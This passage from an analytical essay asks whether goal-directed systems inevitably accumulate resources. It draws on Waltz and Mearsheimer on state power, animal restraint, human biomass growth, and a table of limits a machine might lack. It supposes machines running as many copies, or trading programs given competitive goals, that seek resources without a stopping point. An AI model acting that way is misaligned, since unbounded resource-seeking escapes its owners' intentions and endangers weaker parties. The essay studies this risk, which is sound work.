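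The minority with unlimited wants may matter more than its size suggests. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 want as much money as possible, and each is five times as likely as each of the other 80 to compete for a job that brings great wealth. The 20 would then make up about 56 per cent of the competitors. So most people could be satisfied with a modest amount even if many people in powerful positions are not.

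### Security or as much power as possible

States are closer to the system that step 3 describes, because many face threats to their existence and no higher authority can be relied on to protect them. The international relations theorists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer both start from this situation and assume that states want to survive, but they disagree about how much power survival requires.

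In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that a state's first concern is to keep its position, not to maximize its power. A state that grows too strong frightens others into arming or forming an alliance against it, so it may end up less safe. Mearsheimer replied in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can't be sure what others intend or how much power it will need in ten years, so it is safest when it is much stronger than any rival. He therefore expects great powers to look for chances to gain power at one another's expense until they dominate their own region. He thinks dominating the whole world is practically impossible, largely because armies have trouble crossing oceans.

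Suppose state A has a strength of 40 and its rivals B and C have 35 and 25. A conquers some territory and rises to 50. If B and C respond by joining forces, they have a combined strength of 60, and A has made itself less safe. If each waits for the other to resist, A is now much stronger than either. Waltz expects the alliance to form more often than Mearsheimer does. They therefore disagree largely about how rivals respond, and knowing that A wants to survive isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

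Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany expanded until coalitions defeated them, but the United States came to dominate the Americas without provoking a coalition strong enough to stop it. Mearsheimer cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times, or about 60 per cent. But winning a war doesn't necessarily leave a country safer. States also presumably start wars when they expect to win, so we can't infer from this figure how a typical state would fare if it attacked.

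Some states have deliberately given up military power. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and South Africa dismantled its small nuclear arsenal around 1990. These cases show that a state can pursue survival without collecting every weapon it could have, though they don't refute Mearsheimer, whose theory is about great powers. Costa Rica could also rely on other states for part of its defence, through a regional treaty.

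Great powers that hold back are harder to interpret. Mearsheimer accepts that they avoid expansion when they expect to lose too much by it, and wait for a better opportunity. A satisfied state and an ambitious one that is waiting may behave the same way for decades.

### Modest individuals and a crowded planet

A well-fed lion sleeps instead of hunting for more food, which is enough to refute the claim that every robust steerer keeps gathering resources. Animals also seem reliable enough to count as robust steerers. About half of adult great tits die in a typical year, but that still gives each one a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving an average day, despite frost, hawks and empty feeders, while carrying less fat than it could.

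The defender's better reply is that a population can keep growing even if each animal in it stops eating when full. If each pair of birds raised four young that survived to breed, the population would double every generation, and one pair would have 2,048 descendants in the tenth. Only food, disease, predators or lack of space would stop the growth. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, without any upper limit, even though it can produce animals with limited appetites. However, this argument depends on copying and competition, and a steerer may not be involved in either.

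Humanity is the most worrying example. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that people contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, their livestock 0.1 billion and all wild mammals 0.007 billion. People and their animals therefore make up about 96 per cent of the mass of mammals. Hardly anyone intended this. Most people wanted food, a home and a future for their children, and there are now more than eight billion people. Limiting what each individual wants doesn't limit the total if the number of individuals keeps growing, and the same would be true of a program with modest needs that ran as a billion copies.

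Humanity isn't a single steerer with one target, so we can't infer from its history what such a system would do. But that history shows that the restraint of individuals does little to protect those who are weaker than the whole group. People are restrained towards one another partly because they are roughly equal in strength, a protection wild animals don't have against us. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others.

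Several of the limits in these examples come from having a body, a short life or neighbours of similar strength. A machine might lack these limits, depending on how people build and use it.

| What limits people and animals | Why a machine might lack it | Why it might have it, or something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Being full | Its goal might always reward more | Its goal might have a ceiling or a standard to meet |
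| Tiredness and limited time | It could work all night and run many copies | It may have a deadline or a fixed computing budget |
| Death | Software can move to new hardware | Its task may end, or its owners may replace it |
| The burden of keeping a reserve | Money in an account weighs nothing | Chips and power stations need space, repairs and guarding |
| Social norms | Nobody may have taught it any | It may have learned them in training |
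| Rivals of similar strength | It might become far stronger than anyone else | Other machines, companies and governments may keep it in check |

The factor in the last row probably matters most, because it affects how risky it is to take more. The threat of hawks keeps a tit thin, and the threat of a coalition may keep a state within its borders. A machine that faced no similar threat would be more like the great tits of the late 1950s. But those birds gained only 0.9 grams without the danger, and other drawbacks of extra weight still limited how heavy they grew.

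The causes that keep living things accumulating resources can also apply to machines. Any machine can face uncertainty about its supplies. If its goal is to finish ahead of someone else, it has a reason to compete, because no fixed amount is certain to be enough. Status works the same way, since only one member of a group can be the richest, but a machine can be in this position without caring about status. If two companies each tell a trading program to make more money than the other, neither program has a stopping point, even if both owners would have been content with their first year's profits.
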